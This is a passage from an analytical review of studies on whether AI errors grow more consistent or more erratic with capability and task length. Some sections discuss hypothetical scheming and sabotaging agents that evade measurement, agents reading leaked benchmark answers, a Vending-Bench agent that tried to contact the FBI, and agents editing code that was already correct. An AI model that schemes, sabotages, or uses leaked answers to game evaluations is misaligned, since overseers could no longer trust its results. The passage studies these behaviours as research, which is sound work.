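because the cross term, 2(y − m)(m − f), averages to zero. The first part is the squared bias, which all runs share. The second is the variance between runs. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total:

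error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure is 0 when every run makes the same mistake and 1 when the average answer is exactly right, so all the error comes from variation between runs.

Suppose the right answer is 100. A weak model answers 70 in half its runs and 90 in the other half. A stronger model answers 90 or 106.

| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
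|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Strong model | 98 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 94% |

The stronger model has far less error, and its answers are also closer together. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is so much smaller.

For yes-or-no results, the measure is even more closely tied to accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so on a single task it equals p, the success rate.

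| Success rate | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |

Any improvement on such a task raises error-incoherence, whether the spread between runs grows or shrinks. Over a set of equally weighted tasks, if someone picks one of the agent's failures at random and runs that task again, error-incoherence is the chance that the new run succeeds.

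For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the right answer. If y puts all its probability on the right answer and f is the model's prediction in one run, then

average CE(y, f) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here CE is the cross-entropy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and f̄ is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to sum to one. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

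When each response is a single letter, this version has a simple approximation, which Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out. It is the share of responses that differ from the model's favourite answer, divided by the share that are wrong. They also ran the original study's code on some invented sets of nine responses:

| The nine responses | Error-incoherence |
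|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, three with one wrong answer, two with another | 0.997 |
| Three right, three with one wrong answer, three with another | 0.940 |

Under the definition, the model in the first row gets the maximum score even though it is right eight times out of nine, because its one error departs from its usual answer. Few readers would call such a model incoherent, the word the original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, noted that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as extremely coherent. Hägele and colleagues accepted this and changed the term to "error-incoherence". They explain in their revised summary that they are measuring what errors look like, not how often they happen.

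### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team did the research in summer 2025, so the models it tested are now old. They were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the open-weight Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer.

The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about topics such as their own survival and willingness to be modified. They also worked as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each question or task had at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, the samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each sampled three times, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. The coding results come from 30 complete runs, scored on whether each unit test passed.

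Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning, and also on coding tasks where agents took more actions. It rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level.

Error-incoherence rose on questions that took longer reasoning, even though the models were less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence. The link between accuracy and error-incoherence therefore does not explain this result.

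To check whether longer reasoning was just a sign of a harder question, the researchers split each question's samples at their median length, and each coding task's runs at their median number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. When total error is similar, a higher share of variance also means more variance in absolute terms, so this is evidence that the longer samples and runs varied more.

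The split rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Uncertainty the model already had may cause both the longer reasoning and the more varied answers. Some questions may also have one tempting wrong answer that takes a short argument to reach and several others that take a long one. On those questions, longer reasoning would come with more varied answers whichever model was answering.

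Reasoning budgets are a better test of cause and effect because the experimenters set them. With larger budgets, the models became more accurate, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. The drop was far smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long answers.

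#### The safety questions

The evidence on safety questions is weaker. The multiple-choice results were noisy, and the researchers left out question sets with no noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more general than it was. They also asked the questions without answer options and used a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variance of these numbers rose with reasoning length in nearly all the question sets. But the numbers also reflect differences in wording, and without a target answer, the researchers could not measure bias and compare it with the variance.

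When asked a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. Such switching need not mean that a model has confused values. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may give different answers if a question is ambiguous, or if the model has no preference but must choose.

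### Larger models

To study model size, Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell in the easiest group and rose in the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. The researchers also tested two other open-weight families. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

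Bias and variance both fell as the Qwen3 models grew. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group of questions, but variance fell more slowly on harder ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the total error even as that total fell.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's raw data with four measures of variation that don't divide by total error:

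- how evenly a model's answers are spread over the options (their entropy);
- how often two samples of the same question disagree;
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, the largest model in each of the three families had less spread than the smallest on all four measures. So in these data, the larger, more capable models gave more consistent answers, even on the questions where a greater share of their errors came from inconsistency.

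Error-incoherence can still rise because the small model gets some questions wrong in the same way every time, which adds to its bias but not its variance. When a larger model starts to answer some of these questions correctly, part of that bias disappears and part becomes variance.

Mistakes in the answer keys may partly explain the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume there are no such mistakes. For example, a model might answer 100 easy questions, two of which have wrong keys, and always give the same correct answer to those two. If it gets the other 98 right 90% of the time, its error-incoherence is 83%. If it improves to 99%, its error-incoherence falls to 33%, because the two wrong keys now account for most of its apparent errors. Any mistake that larger models keep making would have the same effect.

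The critical post called the paper's headline claim about larger models "basically false". The team replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since the survey and a further experiment with toy models both showed error-incoherence rising with capability. Their revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent, which fairly describes the benchmark results. The survey is weak evidence here because it recorded opinions about a different kind of coherence.

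Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic puzzles, where models of three sizes fell on the same inverted-U curve.

### The toy optimiser

The further experiment asked whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. This is a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, in this case

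f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The function is shaped like a bowl in four dimensions, with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes it curve 50 times more steeply in some directions than in others, so simple downhill steps do not lead straight to the bottom. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. In testing, each model started from a random point and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

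Error-incoherence rose as the paths got longer. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions.

Their variance, however, comes from comparing 4,096 different starting points, not repeated runs. The models always output the most likely next token, so each starting point led to a single path. The variance therefore measures how unevenly a model performs across situations.

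The bias is also hard to interpret as a wrong goal. Smaller models followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and stalled, which reduced their variance but left them far from the target. Critics objected that this is a lack of ability, since a model can stall without pursuing a different goal.

### What repeated attempts can fix

Error-incoherence is most useful for predicting how much an agent would gain from ensembling, which means combining several attempts into one answer. Averaging E independent attempts leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by E. If a single attempt has squared bias B and variance V, the ensemble's error is B + V/E and its error-incoherence is V/(V + E × B).

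In the earlier example, averaging 16 answers from the strong model would reduce its error from 68 to 8 and its error-incoherence from 94% to 50%. The weak model's error would fall only from 500 to about 406, because most of it is bias. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports this kind of error in coding agents that repeat the same wrong fix in every run.

Hägele and colleagues checked this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They formed ensembles by averaging the probabilities from up to 32 answers, and compared ten ensembles of each size. As expected, variance fell in inverse proportion to ensemble size, and bias stayed the same.

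But actions are harder to average than probabilities. A developer can run a coding agent 16 times and keep the version that passes the tests, but cannot average 16 programs. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a customer's data, it cannot undo that action and combine the attempt with others. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce inconsistency too, but they directly tested only ensembling.

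### From benchmark errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI's determined pursuit of a goal it wasn't trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The team also argues from theory that developers should not expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state determines the probabilities of the next, and very few dynamical systems consistently optimise anything. Critics answered that very few produce grammatical English either, yet language models easily learn to do so through training. AI companies also work hard to build agents that pursue goals over long periods. The team replied that companies train models to make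 fewer errors of every kind, which leaves open which kind will remain. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the theoretical argument cannot predict whether bias or variance will dominate.

The critical post also complained that the paper almost assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well until they have an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal. The team answered that a schemer's failures would be consistent and so would count as bias. This is true if the test includes a situation where the schemer acts on its goal. If the schemer behaves well throughout the test, its hidden goal adds nothing to the measured error, which then reflects only its honest mistakes.

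Error-incoherence can also mislead when an agent adopts a harmful strategy only rarely. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 5 of every 100 runs and behaves well in the rest. Its success rate is 95%, so its error-incoherence is also 95%, which makes the failures look like random accidents. Yet in each of the five bad runs, the agent might competently carry out a single plan from start to finish. Error-incoherence measures whether runs resemble one another, so it does not capture strategy lock-in, which is about consistency within a run. The team has acknowledged that it did not study whether errors within a run are related.

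The same distinction weakens another of the team's replies. The critical post described an imaginary model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should find its high error-incoherence reassuring. The team replied that the model would be safer because any unwanted goal would be unlikely to stay the same between copies or over time. Variance between copies makes it harder for them to work together towards one harmful end, but it is not evidence that a single copy's goal would change partway through a task.

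Hägele and colleagues also note that if developers reward the wrong thing, a model can learn that objective perfectly and still do harm. As models improved, variance would shrink towards zero and bias from the faulty objective would dominate. They believe their benchmarks had no serious faults of this kind, so their results cannot show how common such faults are elsewhere. They conclude that research on faulty objectives has become relatively more important.

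The method also needs a correct answer or a clear target. An agent running a business has neither, so researchers can't tell how much of its result is bias, but they can still measure the variance of its profits directly.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the study on models released in 2026. The closest work is by Graham and colleagues, who ran a different test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions on which a coherent model should have little reason to contradict itself, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and a judge model grouped the answers into incompatible positions.

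The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. They averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each model kept to one position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, were usually much less consistent.

This does not contradict the main finding of Hägele and colleagues, because the test could not reveal an effect of long reasoning. The questions were short, no model worked as an agent, and reasoning was off or set to low effort. Graham and colleagues also chose questions that make contradictions hard to excuse, and they warn that a good score does not prove a model coherent. Twenty samples per question would usually miss a contradiction that appears once in a hundred answers.

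*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar change in the makeup of errors, again in Qwen3 models. The study compared the probabilities that smaller models gave to possible next tokens with those of a stronger reference model, the largest in the same family. It split the average squared disagreement into a squared mean and a variance. Both shrank as the models grew, but the variance's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The study does not replicate the earlier result, because it measured variance between possible next tokens at one point in a text. The mean disagreement may also have shrunk partly because the larger models resembled the reference model more.

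Chakrabarti also found that false claims clustered more in larger models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Yet the larger models made fewer false claims in both situations. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, and multiplying by these ratios shows that the chance after a false one fell from about 80% to 50%.

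The evidence about task length is stronger than the evidence about capability. Longer reasoning was associated with less consistent errors, both across several benchmarks and among samples of the same question. Larger models answered a fixed set of questions more consistently, and the share of their remaining error due to variance rose only in some cases. The team's forecast that failures will become more incoherent therefore depends on people giving models longer tasks faster than the models become reliable at them. The study did not compare those two rates, and it limited its coding agents to an hour and 250 messages per task.

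## What repeated-run tests show across models

When several models repeat the same fixed tasks, the strongest usually get the most consistent results. The weakest can be nearly as consistent, because an agent that fails every time is consistent. Agents that reach the same result may still take very different steps. Some published measures of consistency combine differences between runs with differences between tasks, so a trend is hard to interpret without knowing which differences the measure includes.

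### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

Each model answered every question six times, without web search or code. The strict score, called family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The usual way to estimate such a score is to average over every possible choice of four answers from the six. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible choices are fully correct, so with a single mistake among its 24 answers, a family loses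 two thirds of its credit.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score.

Astra's strict score is higher than expected from its single-try score. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families, since 0.978 to the power of 16 is 0.70. Its mistakes must therefore have clustered in a few families. At least 7.6% of families contained a mistake, and 2.2% of all answers were wrong, so Astra got at most 29% of the answers in those families wrong.

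Weaker models did far worse on the strict score. The lowest of the 18 scored 18.6%, although it solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between these two figures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the models. But since nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once, the gap is close to 100 minus the strict score and adds little information.

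This is consistent with the variance of pass/fail results, which peaks at a 50% success rate, because the exam's questions are easy enough that the leading models score well above 50%.

Among the leading models, however, the ranking does not follow general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scored 73.7%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, below the company's Gemini 4 Neon. Differences in visual perception may explain part of this. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families with images and 57 with text alone, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. Chance also matters, because with only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about ±4.5 points.

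How the researchers chose the questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, this filter may have favoured OpenAI's models, which took the top two places. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

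### Differences between tasks and differences between runs

A family score also mixes inconsistency between runs with inconsistency between variants of a question. A model that always answers three variants correctly and always gets the fourth wrong fails the family, even though its runs never differ. Astra's error rate of up to 29% in its imperfect families could come from occasional errors on all four questions or from one question that it always gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues also define a single-question pass^4, which counts only repeated attempts at the same prompt.

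The same problem is more serious in Khanal and colleagues' variance ratio, the Variance Amplification Factor. They describe it as measuring variation from run to run, but their formula calculates variance across tasks.

In the paper's own results on longer tasks, Llama 3.3 70B solved 68% of web-research tasks, 54% of document tasks and 12% of programming tasks. These differences between subjects make up 23% of the total variance in its results on longer tasks, and that share excludes differences between tasks in the same subject.

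Khanal and colleagues also compare a "capability" ranking with a "reliability" ranking, but both rank models by average success, the first on the shortest tasks and the second on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place (94.9%) to fourth (66.7%). It evidently handles long tasks less well than its rivals do, but a drop in average success does not show how much its results vary from run to run.

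### How often agents repeat their results

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* comes closer to measuring run-to-run variation. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which sets open-ended problems that often require web browsing. The team runs each task several times and calculates

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it is a rescaled variance. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

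The team's first formula was much harsher because of a mistake. It divided an estimate of the variance by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate. But the estimate included the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio was therefore above 1 and the score was negative, so the software replaced it with zero. Four successes in five runs received the same score as an even split. Readers outside the team noticed the problem, and the final version of the paper uses the new formula.

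The new formula has a smaller drawback. With only a few runs, the measured variance tends to be lower than the true variance, so the formula overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score over K runs is 1/K, or 0.2 for five runs. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

These averages group the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy. A score of 1 would mean that an agent's runs were all the same in that respect.

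| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 44–67% | 7 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 71–80% | 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Outcomes were least consistent among agents of moderate accuracy, as the formula p(1 − p) predicts. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, mostly repeated its failures and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. That was nearly as high as the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which had an accuracy of 80.0% and mostly repeated its successes.

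These figures also allow a rough test of whether stronger agents are more consistent than expected from their accuracy alone. An agent's run-to-run variance is (1 − outcome consistency)/4, and its total variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the most accurate agent, these are 0.0375 and 0.16, so 23% of the variance is between runs and the rest is between tasks. The share between runs averages 37% in the least accurate group of agents, 34% in the middle group and 26% in the most accurate group.

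By this measure, the strongest agents' results on a given task depend less on luck. The calculation pools the tasks from the two benchmarks, and the lowest group has only three agents, so the difference between the bottom two groups may be noise.

The Princeton University team finds a less favourable result when it compares model sizes, with smaller models often as consistent as their larger counterparts or more so. The two findings are compatible, since larger models are not always more accurate. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more solution paths available. That explanation needs direct evidence that larger models use more paths, and the scores for the mix and order of actions hardly change with accuracy.

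### Structured and open-ended tasks

The tracker shows moderate gains in reliability over time on structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones. Its latest update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which newer models have since replaced. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

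"Reliability" here covers much more than repeating a result. The overall scores match the average of three parts: consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded prompt, and predictability, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its success. Between the agents at the top and bottom of the table, predictability differs far more than the other two:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
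|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Lowest overall reliability | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

A flat reliability score on open-ended tasks could therefore hide a rise in one component and a fall in another. Consistency can fall even when an agent gets better. Suppose an agent used to fail a GAIA task in all five runs and now succeeds in two. Its accuracy on that task has risen from 0% to 40%, while its outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.04. If models are now starting to solve many open-ended tasks, this alone would hold consistency down, and consistency should recover as they master those tasks. The tracker's published averages cannot show whether this is happening.

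Leaked answers also complicate the results. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working folder or from copies of the dataset online. Finding the answers in every run makes an agent look accurate and consistent, but finding them only in some runs makes it look erratic. The team blocked these routes, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

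### Consistency in how agents work

The tracker's agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied more in the order of those actions. An agent might search, read and calculate in every run, but search first in one and last in another. The order doesn't matter when an agent is gathering facts from three documents, but it does when an agent has to back up a file before deleting it.

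*Confident and Wrong* compares several such measures on the same runs. Its current version, which has a different title and data from the original, tests four models on 50 programming issues from SWE-bench Verified, with five attempts per model at each issue and the same simple scaffold throughout. The table shows the share of runs that fixed the issue and three measures of consistency. Variation in steps is the relative spread in the number of steps per run.

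| Model | Runs that fixed the issue | Variation in steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Claude, the most successful model, was the most consistent in the number of steps it took but the least consistent in the patches it wrote. The paper describes its patches as the most consistent too, but their similarity score is the lowest of the four models. Claude reached working fixes through different edits, which is harmless if they all pass the tests. Gemini had the highest similarity for both commands and patches, partly because it got stuck repeating the same commands. Across all 200 combinations of model and issue, the number of steps varied almost independently of command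 and patch similarity.

Even the ranking by steps depends on whether spread is absolute or relative. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run and Claude averaged 53.3. Multiplying these averages by the relative variation gives a standard deviation of roughly 3 steps for GPT-5 and 9 for Claude, so Claude varies more in absolute terms, while GPT-5 varies more relative to its average.

#### Do capable models melt down more often?

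Khanal and colleagues say that they do, and call this a paradox. But their detector flagged only two of the four strongest models at high rates:

| Model | Success on the longest tasks | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

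The last four columns give the share of runs flagged at each task length. Kimi K2.5 was as successful as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks, with about a fifth as many meltdowns. Both models with high meltdown rates had fewer meltdowns on long tasks than on medium ones, so the rates also do not rise steadily with length.

The detector is designed to trigger only when the mix of tools is varied and that variety suddenly rises, so that steady exploration does not set it off. But after calibration, the threshold for the rise was zero, so any increase met the second condition.

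Weaker models may also have had fewer chances to trigger the meltdown detector. The test software stopped a run when the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, so a model that broke down by repeating itself would end its run without a recorded meltdown. A model that gave up early also had less time to trigger the detector. On the longest tasks, the detector typically triggered at step 17 for DeepSeek V3 and step 24 for MiniMax M2.5. The data therefore do not establish that capable models lose control more often.

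### Agents that repeat the same mistake

Repeated runs can agree and still all be wrong. *Confident and Wrong* uses the term "silent semantic failure" for an issue where all five runs submit a patch but none of the patches passes the tests. A company that checks only whether its agent submitted a patch would count all five runs as successes.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Silent failures, out of 50 issues | Share of failed runs from these issues |
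|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 33 | 80% |

The two models that fixed the most issues had the fewest silent failures. Gemini had so few partly because it often submitted nothing, so the user could at least see that it had failed. For every model, most issues were fixed either in all five runs or in none. Most of the variance was therefore between issues, and rerunning the agent after a failure would seldom have helped.

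An agent that fails to fix an issue in all five runs might still fix it occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of success per run, it will fail all five 59% of the time. Some of the silent failures were probably issues of this kind.

The paper attributes these failures to the agent misreading the issue in the same way each time and so making the same wrong fix. As evidence, it reports that GPT-5's five failed patches for the same issue had a textual similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches for unrelated issues. But this baseline is too low, because any two patches for the same issue are likely to edit the same files and use the same names.

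A better comparison is with the similarity of each model's patches across all issues. Assuming that the paper used the same textual measure for both, the failed patches were not unusually alike:

| Model | Patches for all issues | Patches for silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.26 |

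Claude was the only model whose failed patches were more alike than its patches in general. The agents may well have misread these issues in the same way each time, but textual similarity is not enough to establish this, because patches for the same issue ordinarily resemble each other.

The overlap between models is more persuasive. All four models failed to fix the same 8 of the 50 issues in every run, and 7 issues were silent failures for at least three of the four. These issues may have misleading descriptions or be too hard. In either case, agreement between two models would not be good evidence that a patch is correct.

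Prompts designed to prevent misreadings had little effect. Requiring agents to explain the bug and their planned fix before editing code changed GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 first had to write a test that failed because of the bug, its success rate was 44.0%, although its silent failures fell from 19 issues to 16. An agent that has misunderstood a bug can still give a clear explanation or write a test based on that misunderstanding.

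In another experiment, *Confident and Wrong* gave the agents bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. The right response was to leave the code alone, but every model edited it in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 was the only model that often declined to act, in 40% of its runs. An agent that made the same unnecessary edit every time would score well on a test that measured only consistency.

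### The direction for each measure

None of these tests isolates capability, because the models also differ in developer, training and typical run length. The comparison of four coding agents is especially weak evidence of a trend. With those limits, the relation between consistency and capability depends on the measure:

| Study | Task type | Repeats | Measure | Relation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
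| Kelly and colleagues | Easy questions with text and images | 6 per question | All 16 answers in a family correct | Stronger models are more consistent overall, but the order among the leaders does not follow general ability |
| Princeton University | Customer service and open-ended problems | Several per task | Same outcome in each run | Lowest at middling accuracy, highest among the most accurate agents |
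| Princeton University | Customer service and open-ended problems | Several per task | Same order of actions | No clear relation with accuracy |
| Khanal and colleagues | Programming, web research and documents | 3 per task | Variance over longer tasks divided by variance over shorter ones | Higher in stronger models, mostly because of their success rates; does not isolate variation between runs |
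| Khanal and colleagues | Programming, web research and documents | 3 per task | Share of runs with a "meltdown" | High in two of the four strongest models, low in the other eight |
| *Confident and Wrong* | Programming issues | 5 per issue | Relative variation in number of steps | Lowest in the strongest model and highest in the weakest, with the middle two out of order |
| *Confident and Wrong* | Programming issues | 5 per issue | Similarity of patches | Lowest in the strongest model, with no clear order among the rest |
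| *Confident and Wrong* | Programming issues | 5 per issue | Issues on which every run submits a failing patch | Fewer in the two strongest models |

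## What simulated businesses and markets show

As models improve on a fixed set of questions, their scores all approach the same maximum. Stronger agents seem most likely to vary more from run to run in simulated businesses, where profit has no set maximum and an agent can make money in many ways. Measured in money, the spread between runs does tend to grow with ability in these simulations, though sometimes only slightly. It usually shrinks as a share of the average result.

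### Vending-Bench

The best-known of these simulations comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) described the first version, in which an agent ran a single vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock from suppliers by email and set its own prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs.

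Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Only three of its five runs gained money, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. The standard deviation across all five must have been at least $1,580, or 71% of the five-run average.

In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock and identified higher weekend sales. In its shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, and so failed to stock the machine. It then tried to close the business and, when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, tried to contact the FBI.

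The weakest models produced more similar results partly because they did so little. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku sold 23 items and finished with $373. An agent can lose little more than its starting money, but its possible gains have no fixed limit, so the dollar spread can grow more once some runs succeed.

Those models are long out of date. Vending-Bench 2, the current version, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and Epoch AI reports the average of five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

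One bad decision can greatly change a run's result. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one run of Claude Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for an overpriced "membership". The model did much better on its "High" reasoning setting than on "Max", possibly because longer reasoning filled its context sooner and forced it to summarise and discard its history more often. Comparisons between models therefore also need to control for reasoning effort.

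### Spread in money and relative spread

Suppose a weak agent earns $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500, and a stronger one earns $8,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. The stronger agent's spread is four times as large in dollars but half as large relative to its average, at 25% rather than 50%. An owner who has to cover a bad year needs to know the dollar figure. The relative figure is better for judging how closely a typical run matches the agent's average.

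*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best real data for this comparison. Fifteen models each ran a simulated cross-border shop ten times, starting with $80,000 and facing the same market conditions each time. The table groups the models by average final net worth and gives each group's average for every measure.

| Models | Final net worth | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Runs that kept the starting capital |
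|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | $152,998 | $39,021 | 25% | 49 of 50 |
| Middle five | $88,891 | $38,605 | 45% | 22 of 50 |
| Bottom five | $41,043 | $33,592 | 89% | 3 of 50 |

The top group finished with nearly four times as much money as the bottom group, but the spread of its results in dollars was only 16% larger. Individual models varied a good deal around this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the highest average and the largest standard deviation, $66,641, while GPT-5.5, in fifth place, had the smallest standard deviation, $18,816.

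Relative spread also depends on whether it is measured against final net worth or profit. Net worth includes the $80,000 each agent started with, while profit does not. Opus 4.8's standard deviation was 39% of its average net worth but 263% of its average profit. As a share of average profit, the standard deviation was 41% to 62% for the top five models and 132% to 541% for the next four. The remaining six lost money on average, which makes the ratio meaningless. Stronger models still look steadier by this measure, but there is no clear trend within the top five.

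#### A year of online trading

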